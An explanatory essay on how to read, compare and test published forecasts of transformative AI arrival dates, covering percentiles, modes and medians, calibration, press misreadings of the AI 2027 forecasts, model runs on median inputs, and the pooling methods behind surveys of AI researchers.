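# Comparing and Testing Forecasts of Transformative AI as They Change

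## What a forecast date and its range say

Forecasts of transformative AI estimate when AI systems will become capable enough to change the world on a large scale. Forecasters define that threshold differently. Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, loosely sets it at AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Others ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most mental work, or about something narrower, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers. The arrival date is when AI first meets the chosen milestone. Because nobody knows that date, a forecaster has a spread of belief over many possible dates, and the year reported in headlines is one number taken from that spread.

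Much of the public discussion draws on forecasts from a handful of publishers. The AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has updated its forecasts several times since. Metaculus, a website, pools the predictions of hundreds of forecasters. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 they gave AGI, on a four-part definition, a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly poll of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. Katja Grace and her co-workers survey researchers who publish in the leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered in October 2023.

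METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) supplies the time horizon, a measure that forecasters extrapolate. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) rated the trend in this measure the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were looking for alternatives, partly because it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation.

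### From a curve to a date

A complete forecast of an arrival date is a probability distribution. It gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each future date. These probabilities, plotted against time, form the cumulative curve, which starts near zero and never falls.

A percentile is a date read off this curve. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of having arrived. The median is the 50th percentile, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after it. The quartiles are the 25th and 75th percentiles. A central interval leaves equal probability on each side, so an 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The curve also gives the probability of arrival by a chosen date. In November, for example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65%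 chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

Two other common summaries in statistics are the mode and the mean. The mode is the most likely date, where the cumulative curve is steepest. The mean is the average of all possible dates, each weighted by its probability.

The mode, median and mean are equal on a symmetrical bell curve, but distributions of arrival dates are rarely symmetrical. The milestone cannot arrive earlier than now but might take a very long time, so the distribution has a long tail on the late side. The lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a convenient curve of this shape.

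Suppose a forecaster's belief about the wait, in years from now, is lognormal with a median of 8 and quartiles of 4 and 16. The upper quartile is twice the median and the lower quartile half of it. On a bell curve the quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is ln 2 / 0.674, or about 1.03. The other summaries follow:

- mode = 8 × exp(−σ²), about 2.8 years
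- mean = 8 × exp(σ²/2), about 13.6 years
- 80% interval = 8 × exp(±1.28σ), about 2.1 to 30 years

With the clock starting in January 2027, the same belief gives these dates:

| Summary | Years from now | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.1 | early 2029 | 10% |
| Mode | 2.8 | late 2029 | 15% |
| Lower quartile | 4 | start of 2031 | 25% |
| Median | 8 | start of 2035 | 50% |
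| Mean | 13.6 | mid-2040 | 70% |
| Upper quartile | 16 | start of 2043 | 75% |
| 90th percentile | 30 | late 2056 | 90% |

So three newspapers could report that this forecaster expects the milestone in 2029, 2035 and 2040 respectively, and each would be using a legitimate summary of the same curve. The mode, 2029, is the easiest to misread. She gives an 85% chance that the milestone will come later, and only about an 8% chance that it will come in even the most likely twelve-month period, so the mode is not a date she is betting on.

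Ord describes a real forecast with this shape, a curve for TED-AI that Kokotajlo had published before the November update. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord remarks that almost everyone would take "4 years", the distance to the median, to mean something like three to five years, even though Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance to a wait of more than 25 years.

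*AI 2027* took its name from what was then Kokotajlo's median, as Ord notes, but by publication that median had moved later and 2027 was only his mode. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained in a note added some months after publication that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander had already said this at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

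Forecasts from a computer model also come with a number that is easy to mistake for a median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project distinguishes the median arrival date from the "arrival date with median parameters". To get the median, the forecaster runs the model thousands of times with inputs drawn from their ranges and takes the middle result. To get the other number, she sets every input to its median and runs the model once. The two can differ. Suppose a milestone requires two stages in sequence, each with an independent lognormal duration with a median of 4 years and the same σ as above. Setting both durations to their medians gives 8 years, but the median of the total is about 9.9 years, because a long delay in either stage is enough to make the total long.

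The model's builders may also believe something different from its output. An all-things-considered forecast is a person's final view after adjusting for whatever the model leaves out. In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median for automated coding about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model was too slow in its later stages.

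### When the milestone may never arrive

The lognormal curve approaches 100%, so a forecaster who uses it unaltered assumes that the milestone will come eventually. Many people doubt that. A war, a ban or an unforeseen obstacle might prevent it for good. If a forecaster gives this a 20% chance, their cumulative curve levels off at 80%.

Some of the usual summaries then have no finite value. The curve never reaches 90%, so there is no 90th percentile and no 80% interval with a finite upper end. The mean is infinite too, because any probability of "never", however small, adds an infinite wait to the average. The median still exists but is later. If the forecaster in the example keeps her lognormal curve for the cases where the milestone arrives and adds a 20% chance that it never will, her median rises from 8 years to about 11 and her upper quartile from 16 to about 39. Her mode stays at 2.8.

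Published forecasts sometimes give separate figures for whether an event will happen and when. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability that it would happen. Assuming it does, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

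Someone who held exactly those beliefs would give a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of arrival by 2050 and would reach 50% only at some point between 2050 and 2065, so 2050 is not the even-odds date. This calculation is rough for the panel as a whole, because medians of separate answers need not combine this way. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 as well as no arrival at all.

### What makes a range good

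An 80% interval can be judged right or wrong only alongside the forecaster's other 80% intervals. If a milestone arrives outside one interval, the forecaster may have been overconfident, or this may be one of the misses she expected for a fifth of her intervals.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Coverage is the share of a set of intervals that turn out to contain the true value. Over a hundred settled questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the answer about eighty times, with the misses split fairly evenly between too early and too late. Coverage of 55% would mean that her ranges are too narrow, and coverage of 98% that they are too wide. (Formal tests have to allow for luck, and for questions that are still open.)

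Anyone can get full coverage by giving a range from tomorrow to the end of time, so sharpness, which is how narrow a forecaster's ranges are whatever the outcome, matters too. The forecaster in the example has an 80% interval 28 years wide. A rival with the same median and quartiles of 6 and 10.7 years would have an 80% interval from about 4.6 to 13.8 years, or roughly 9 years wide. That is far more useful for making decisions, provided the rival has grounds for it. A forecaster who narrows a range without evidence will lose coverage.

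These definitions affect how to judge a forecaster whose year has passed. Ord observes that academics may mean a named year as a median, while most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. In *AI #194* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that events come later than the median of a well-calibrated forecast half the time. If 2027 passes quietly, he would still take away some credibility, about as much as the pollster Nate Silver would have deserved to lose had Hillary Clinton won in 2016, when Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance and others were 99% sure of Clinton. That seems about right for a single outcome to which the forecaster had given substantial probability.

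### Belief about a date and error in a measurement

Charts of AI forecasts often have shaded bands that may be unrelated to how uncertain anyone is about the date. A confidence interval describes the precision of an estimate made from a sample. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time over many repeated samples.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that researchers on average gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey's chart has a 95% confidence band around the average curve, and the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022. The later survey had almost four times as many participants, and quadrupling a sample roughly halves the error in its average, so the thinner band does not show that researchers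 had become surer of the date or had begun to agree. Grace and colleagues warn in the caption that it does not mean the predictions were converging, and they plot a selection of individual answers, which vary widely.

With enough respondents, the confidence band would shrink almost to a line even if every respondent were still unsure of the date by decades. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average view of AI researchers, so a narrow band would not mean that the arrival date of transformative AI was known precisely.

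The same caution applies to estimates of how fast AI is moving now. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. The current rate already has a true value, so better records could narrow that range immediately. A forecaster can use the estimate to predict an arrival date, but the date will be more uncertain because it also depends on what happens between now and then.

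### Planning by a range

People who use these forecasts mostly want to know whether a piece of work will be finished before the milestone arrives, and a single date is a poor guide to that. In the lognormal example, someone considering a five-year project could look at the mode of 2.8 years and give up, or look at the median of 8 years and feel safe. The curve gives about a 32% chance that the milestone arrives before the project is done, which is a serious risk but an acceptable one for many projects.

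Ord reasons this way about writing a book, which he thinks would need five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He also divides Kokotajlo's curve by American presidential term, which gives 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that term would ignore 65% of the probability.

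In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

People who agree on a forecast and its range can still disagree about how much effort should go to each part of the range. One commenter on Ord's essay put a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. The commenter accepted much of the argument for broad ranges but still thought that most people should work on the early end, arguing that early arrival is more dangerous and that work aimed at it transfers well if AI comes late. Ord agrees that governments and academics should hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more to produce benefits.

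## Matching two published dates before comparing them

Reporters usually describe a revised forecast by subtracting the old year from the new one. The difference measures a change of mind only if both years give the same person's view of the same event, summarised in the same way. Often they don't, because forecasters redefine milestones and rebuild models between updates. The easiest number to quote may also be of a different kind from one publication to the next.

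### What has to match

The first step is to check that both dates refer to the same milestone, because forecasts for milestones that sound alike can be decades apart. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Smaller differences probably do more harm because fewer readers notice them. In April 2025 the group's main milestone was the superhuman coder (SC), which its *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that does a company's coding work 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland's median for SC was 2030, and he added a year to get his median for TED-AI. By January 2026 his TED-AI median was January 2035. Subtracting the old SC date from the new TED-AI date therefore overstates his revision by a year.

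The group has since replaced SC with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. AC is somewhat easier to achieve than SC, so a date labelled "coding automation" could move earlier without anyone's beliefs changing.

The next thing to match is the summary statistic. The forecaster in the lognormal example had a mode of 2029 and a median of 2035. A newspaper that quoted her mode one month and her median the next would report a six-year delay when she had not changed her mind. A forecast can also change while the published year stays the same. *AI 2027* gave 2027 only as a most likely year. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team, would likely arrive in 2027. "Likely" is a stronger claim than "most likely year",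 although SAR is also an earlier milestone than AGI.

A model's output and its builder's own view need separate records. In April 2025 the model's SC date was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030. In December 2025 the new model, run with his settings, gave a median of late 2030 for AC, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Comparing the old output with his new view gives a delay of three and a half years, while comparing the two outputs, or his two views, gives about two. All three comparisons use an earlier date for SC and a later one for AC, an easier milestone, so his revision for either milestone alone was probably larger. Kokotajlo kept the model's median as his own but widened the spread in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

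Forecasts also rest on assumptions about what people will do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 if development continues at full speed, and a 25% chance of a long pause that would prevent arrival by then. Her overall chance of arrival by that date is 37.5% (0.75 × 0.5), so her unconditional median is later than 2030. If she publishes the unconditional median in spring and the full-speed median in autumn, her forecast will seem to have moved earlier. The AI Futures Project admitted to a similar ambiguity in August 2026. Its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. The forecasts now assume the fastest technically feasible pace, so part of any change between forecasts from before and after that month may come from the clarified assumption.

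Two ranges are comparable only if they use the same interval level. The lognormal forecaster's 50% interval runs from 2031 to 2043, and her 80% interval from early 2029 to late 2056. If she published the 80% interval first and the 50% interval later, she would look much more certain than before. The level can also decide whether two ranges overlap, so any claim about overlap should state it. A second forecast with the same shape but a median wait of 1.8 years instead of 8 has a 50% interval from late 2027 to mid-2030, which does not overlap the first forecast's. Its 80% interval runs from mid-2027 to late 2033 and overlaps the first forecast's by more than four years.

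A forecast that names only a year has to be assigned a point within that year before it can be compared with another. In its record of past forecasts, the AI Futures Project places "2030" at 2030.5, the middle of the year, and "end of 2029" at 2030.0. Kokotajlo gave a median of roughly the end of 2029 in August 2025 and "around 2030" in November. The named years differ by one, but under this convention the forecasts are only half a year apart. If he meant early 2030, his median had hardly changed.

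### The January 2026 headlines

Several of these mismatches appeared together in January 2026, days after the AI Futures Project released its new model. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline, with autonomous coding moving from 2027 to the early 2030s, and gave 2034 for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner ran the same story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also reported a change from 2027 to the 2030s for coding and gave 2034 for superintelligence. It described the change as a delay of about three years, although it also said the scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027, at least six years before 2034.

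Both newspapers qualified the older date. They called 2027 a "most likely" date and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The Guardian added that some of the authors had longer timelines. An attentive reader therefore had reason to doubt the subtraction, but neither newspaper gave the figures needed to redo it.

The team kept the 2027 date even after Kokotajlo's median moved later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, but accepted that any particular detailed story may be unlikely.

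Later in January the AI Futures Project published a correction, which also covered articles in the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. It made three complaints:

- Some of the articles implied that the authors had once been confident of 2027. They never were.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. The Post also compared the old mode with a new median that Kokotajlo had posted, which at least kept to one person's views.
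- The same four newspapers treated the dates displayed by default on the project's website as Kokotajlo's. They came from Lifland's settings, as a note at the top left of the site explained. The group has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

A fair comparison takes each man's own median for AGI, which the group equates with TED-AI, at both dates:

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
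|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 (2028.5) | December 2030 (2030.95) | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 (2031.5) | January 2035 (2035.0) | 3.5 years later |

The April entries give only a year, so each change could be off by up to half a year in either direction. Kokotajlo's April entry also comes from a statement about the "intelligence explosion", though he had given 2028 for AGI two months earlier.

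The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later by years, but wrong about how far they had moved and whose forecasts they were. Kokotajlo's 2027 mode and Lifland's January 2035 median are 7.5 years apart. One year of that gap is the difference between Kokotajlo's mode and his median in April 2025. His actual revision accounts for about 2.5 years, and the other 4 are a disagreement between him and Lifland. The newspapers used model output for superintelligence instead of these medians, but their seven-year gap mixed the same kinds of difference.

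The authors accepted some of the blame, calling the comparison wrong "but tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten and the note that Kokotajlo and colleagues later added to the scenario had both mentioned the medians, but a reporter on deadline could easily miss them. Readers could also have misunderstood the AI Futures Project's December announcement, which described a shift of roughly three to five years "in our median for full coding automation". That figure was the difference between the results of two models, both run with Lifland's estimates, but a reader could reasonably have taken it for the change in the authors' own forecasts.

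In its next update, in April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's AC median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This update is much easier to interpret than the previous one because each comparison uses the same person, milestone and statistic, so the difference between the two dates shows how far the forecast moved.

### Running a model on median inputs

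The website's default dates came from a single run on median inputs, which doesn't always give the median arrival date. It generally does when only one input is uncertain. For example, if slower progress always means later arrival, the median rate of progress gives the median date. With two or more uncertain inputs, the date from such a run can differ from the median.

Suppose a milestone arrives as soon as either of two research approaches succeeds. Each approach will take 3, 6 or 12 years with equal probability, independently of the other. The median for each is 6 years, so a run on median inputs gives 6 years. But there are nine equally likely combinations, and the earlier success decides the arrival time in each:

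| | B takes 3 years | B takes 6 years | B takes 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A takes 3 years** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A takes 6 years** | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| **A takes 12 years** | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Five of the nine results are 3 years, so the median arrival time is 3 years, half the 6 years that the single run on median inputs gives. If the milestone instead needs both approaches to succeed, it arrives when the later one does. Five of the nine results are then 12 years, so the median is 12, but the single run still gives 6. The single run can therefore give a date that is too late or too early, depending on how the model combines its inputs, and a reader cannot correct for the error without seeing the simulations.

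Accounting for uncertainty in the inputs sometimes changes the forecast date only slightly. In November 2026, a simple extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues put SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether they included that uncertainty. The difference can be larger when the uncertainty is between two distinct assumptions. In one of the April 2025 models, median inputs gave SC in January 2027 if the growth of time horizons was speeding up, and in September 2028 if growth was steadily exponential. A single run can use only one of these assumptions, whereas a set of simulations can include both in proportion to their probability.

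The date from a run on median inputs is misleading when quoted as a person's forecast, but such a run is still useful for explaining why a model's dates have changed. The AI Futures Project compared single runs of its old and new models and found that SC arrived five years later in the new one. It attributed about two years of the delay to a smaller boost from AI-assisted research before SC, and about one year each to revised input estimates, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need. Tracing these causes through two whole distributions would be much harder.

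### Dates without probabilities

Many influential statements about AI give a date but no probability. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, among other abilities. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make the statement testable in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

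The author first had to define the milestone, and inferred from Anthropic's descriptions that powerful AI could automate practically all AI research, practically all scientific research that people can do remotely at any given company in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI systems obviously cannot do these things at the start of July 2027, the author would count the prediction as clearly false. Judging it might take longer if companies keep their strongest systems private.

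The last thing to match is the probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, elsewhere used phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean only more than 25%. Redwood Research settled on about 50%, and the author's own estimate for the same milestone and date was about 6%. That estimate predates the acceleration METR reported in November 2026, so it should not be taken as anyone's current view.

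If Anthropic meant a 50% chance, early 2027 is a median and can be compared with other people's medians. If it meant 25%, the date is a lower quartile, and the median may be years later (four years later in the lognormal example). The probability also changes how much anyone should learn from the outcome. A forecaster who gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by the deadline gave a 94% chance that it would not. If it doesn't arrive, the result favours that forecaster over Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 if Anthropic meant 50%, but only about 1.25 if it meant 25%. If it arrives on time, the result favours Anthropic by a factor of about eight if it meant 50%, or four if it meant 25%. Redwood's author similarly says, without the arithmetic, that one miss at 50% should not change people's views too much, but that those who made the prediction should admit that it failed.

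A single stated probability is better than none, but converting it into a median still takes guesswork. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. The AI Futures Project converts these, with many caveats, into medians of about 2070 and 2050. That twenty-year shift depends on a guess about the rest of each probability curve, so it is better to compare the probabilities he reported, which rose ten percentage points for the same date.

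### Charts of many people's dates

Trackers plot many people's forecasts together, which creates more chances for a mismatch. A prominent tracker is *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research and forecasting tools. It plots medians for thirteen individuals, FutureSearch itself and the Metaculus community at four points between 2023 and April 2026.

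The chart is weakest on the milestone. Its title refers to all cognitive labour, but its working definition requires only that AI can do "most purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The author concedes that even this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. The bars around the medians are "approximate confidence intervals" with no stated level, so readers can learn very little from whether two people's bars overlap. The chart also shows a median for Amodei, although Redwood's author had to guess the probability behind his and Anthropic's statements. FutureSearch rounds the dates on which people made their forecasts, so an update from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025".

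These faults do the most damage when comparing different people's forecasts. If two medians on the chart are three years apart, the forecasters may disagree about AI, or they may have different events in mind. Comparing one person's successive dates is safer, provided the person kept to one definition, because an unusual definition then affects both dates. The chart's main finding rests on comparisons of successive dates. Most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. This is decent evidence of a common change of direction, though the 2026 result leaves out anyone who saw the same news and found no reason to publish a new date.

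Forecasts from different people are easier to compare when each person gives a probability for the same milestone by the same deadline. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing reactions to the METR report in November 2026, complained that different people were talking about different things. He then gave his own view as a probability, putting the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Lifland and his co-authors thought SAR in 2027 likely, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Reduced to yes or no, these forecasts would conflict, but the probabilities might be only ten or twenty points apart. Some of that gap could disappear if Mowshowitz was allowing for a slowdown that the others had excluded.

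## Ranges drawn from surveys and panels

A survey combines hundreds of forecasts into one curve or range, and the width of that range can mean three different things. It may show how unsure each respondent is about the date, how far apart the respondents' medians are, or just the sampling error in the group's average, which arises because the researchers heard from only some members of a profession. Readers can learn something about when a milestone might arrive from the first two, but very little from sampling error.

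### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

Suppose three forecasters each give a probability distribution for the arrival of the same milestone:

| Forecaster | Mean arrival date | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2 years | 4 |
| Ben | 2036 | 4 years | 16 |
| Chloe | 2042 | 8 years | 64 |

To pool them, imagine choosing one forecaster at random and then drawing a date from that person's distribution. Over many draws the dates average 2036, and their variance follows a rule called the law of total variance:

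total variance = average of the personal variances + variance of the personal means

The personal variances average 28. The personal means are 2030, 2036 and 2042, so their variance around 2036 is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24. The total variance is therefore 52, and the pooled standard deviation is about 7.2 years. Personal uncertainty accounts for 54% of the variance and disagreement for 46%.

The rule works because the gap between a drawn date and 2036 is the sum of two gaps, one between the date and the forecaster's own mean and one between that mean and 2036. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because each forecaster's dates average to that forecaster's mean, so only the two squared gaps remain.

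Very different groups can produce pooled ranges of about the same width. If all three forecasters had a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of 7.2 years, they would agree completely and the pooled range would be just as wide. It would also be about as wide if each were certain of a different date, such as 2027, 2036 and 2045. Working out whom to trust would be very useful in that second group, where at least two people are wrong, but it would be no use in the group that agrees.

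Of the three, only sampling error shrinks as the group grows. Suppose a researcher surveys 300 people whose personal means vary as much as those of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The standard error of the average would be √24 / √300, or about 0.28 years, so a 95% confidence interval would extend less than seven months either side of 2036. The pooled standard deviation would still be 7.2 years.

The calculation does not work for arrival dates if any forecaster gives "never" some probability, because that person's mean is then infinite. It works better for quantities with finite limits, such as the percentage of working hours in which people use AI.

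*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applied it to questions of that kind from the first three waves of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly poll. Panelists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each quantity. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and mixed the curves into a pooled distribution. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, personal uncertainty made up 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts made up 51%. This is an average over forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and benchmark scores, so the split may not hold for AGI dates.

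One of the questions was what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, and Murphy and colleagues report three ranges around it:

| Range | Values | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Uncertainty and disagreement together |
| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9% to 30% | Disagreement |
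| Median 25th percentile to median 75th percentile | 9% to 28% | Individual experts' uncertainty |

Quoting "9% to 30%" as the experts' uncertainty would be off by only two points here, but it would still be reporting the wrong quantity. On a question where the experts were all unsure but agreed with one another, the same mistake would make them look nearly certain.

The pooled range also has weaknesses. Panelists gave no estimates below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the tails come from the fitted curves. Murphy and colleagues also cite statistical work showing that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way gives a badly calibrated result. If each expert's range is already wide enough, adding the disagreement between experts tends to make the pooled range too wide.

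### How the surveys of AI researchers make one curve

Grace and her co-workers surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and their published dates come from a similar kind of pooling. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, set out the method:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone.
2. The researchers fit a gamma curve to the three points. This is a cumulative curve that starts at zero and can have a long late tail.
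3. For each future year, they average the probabilities from everyone's curves.
4. They read the aggregate dates off this average curve.

A published 50% date is therefore the year in which the average probability reaches 50%. If three respondents gave probabilities of 95%, 40% and 15% for arrival by 2047, the average would be 50% and the aggregate date would be 2047, although none of them gave 2047 a probability of 50%.

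Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much these choices matter. Replacing the gamma curves with others that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the aggregate, even though some of the gamma fits were very poor. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%.

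The type of average matters more. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean gives later dates at the low end of the curve and earlier dates at the high end, so the group looks more certain. Adamczewski used the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

He was far more confident that charts should show how widely respondents differ. When he combined the answers about automating all tasks and all occupations, he found that the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, whereas Grace and colleagues draw a narrow confidence band around the average.

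### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The surveys' two broadest milestones sound almost the same. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is achieved when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. In both cases respondents are supposed to consider only whether this is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. Grace and colleagues report these aggregate 50% dates:

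| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The FAOL date came forward by 48 years over the same period. Researchers changed their nearer-term forecasts much less. The 10% date for HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, and the 50% dates for 32 narrower tasks moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later.

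The wording of the questions had an even larger effect than the events of that year. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap but point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking through concrete jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

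People who quote the survey seem to prefer the earlier of its two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 academic works that cited it and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the earlier one, for HLMI, and the other gave both. In his own analysis, he weights the two questions equally and gets a 50% date of 2073.

Forecasts also differ depending on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, and asked for the chance of arrival within each. The aggregate 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents asked for years and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. The inconsistency is already present in the raw answers that Adamczewski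 tabulates, before any curve-fitting. The median answer for when HLMI would reach a 50% chance was 20 years, but the median probability given for HLMI within 20 years was only 30%.

Nobody knows which wording gives the more accurate forecast, and the two wordings produced forecasts 17 years apart, a larger difference than the 13-year revision. The revision still looks like a real change in opinion, because both surveys used both wordings and combined them with equal weight. Among people asked for years, the change since 2022 was statistically significant. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years from the combined 2022 answers. So the surveys are better evidence of a shift toward earlier dates than of the date researchers expect.

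The 2023 answers are also old by now, although no results from a later survey in the series appear to be public. When the journal version of the paper came out in October 2025, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented it as a survey that researchers had released that month. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports even older answers, collected in 2012 and 2013. A list of forecasts sorted by publication date would put both surveys after *AI 2027*.

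### When different people answer

An average forecast can move because people changed their minds or because different people answered. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If the Asian-educated share of a sample rose from 30% to 60% and nobody changed their mind, the average of the two groups' dates, weighted by size, would move 3.3 years earlier.

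The sample changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022 the researchers contacted only people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. When they looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, they found opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the new venues are unlikely to have caused the 13-year shift.

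Differences between people who answer and people who ignore the email are harder to rule out. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague about the subject and offered payment, both to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate.

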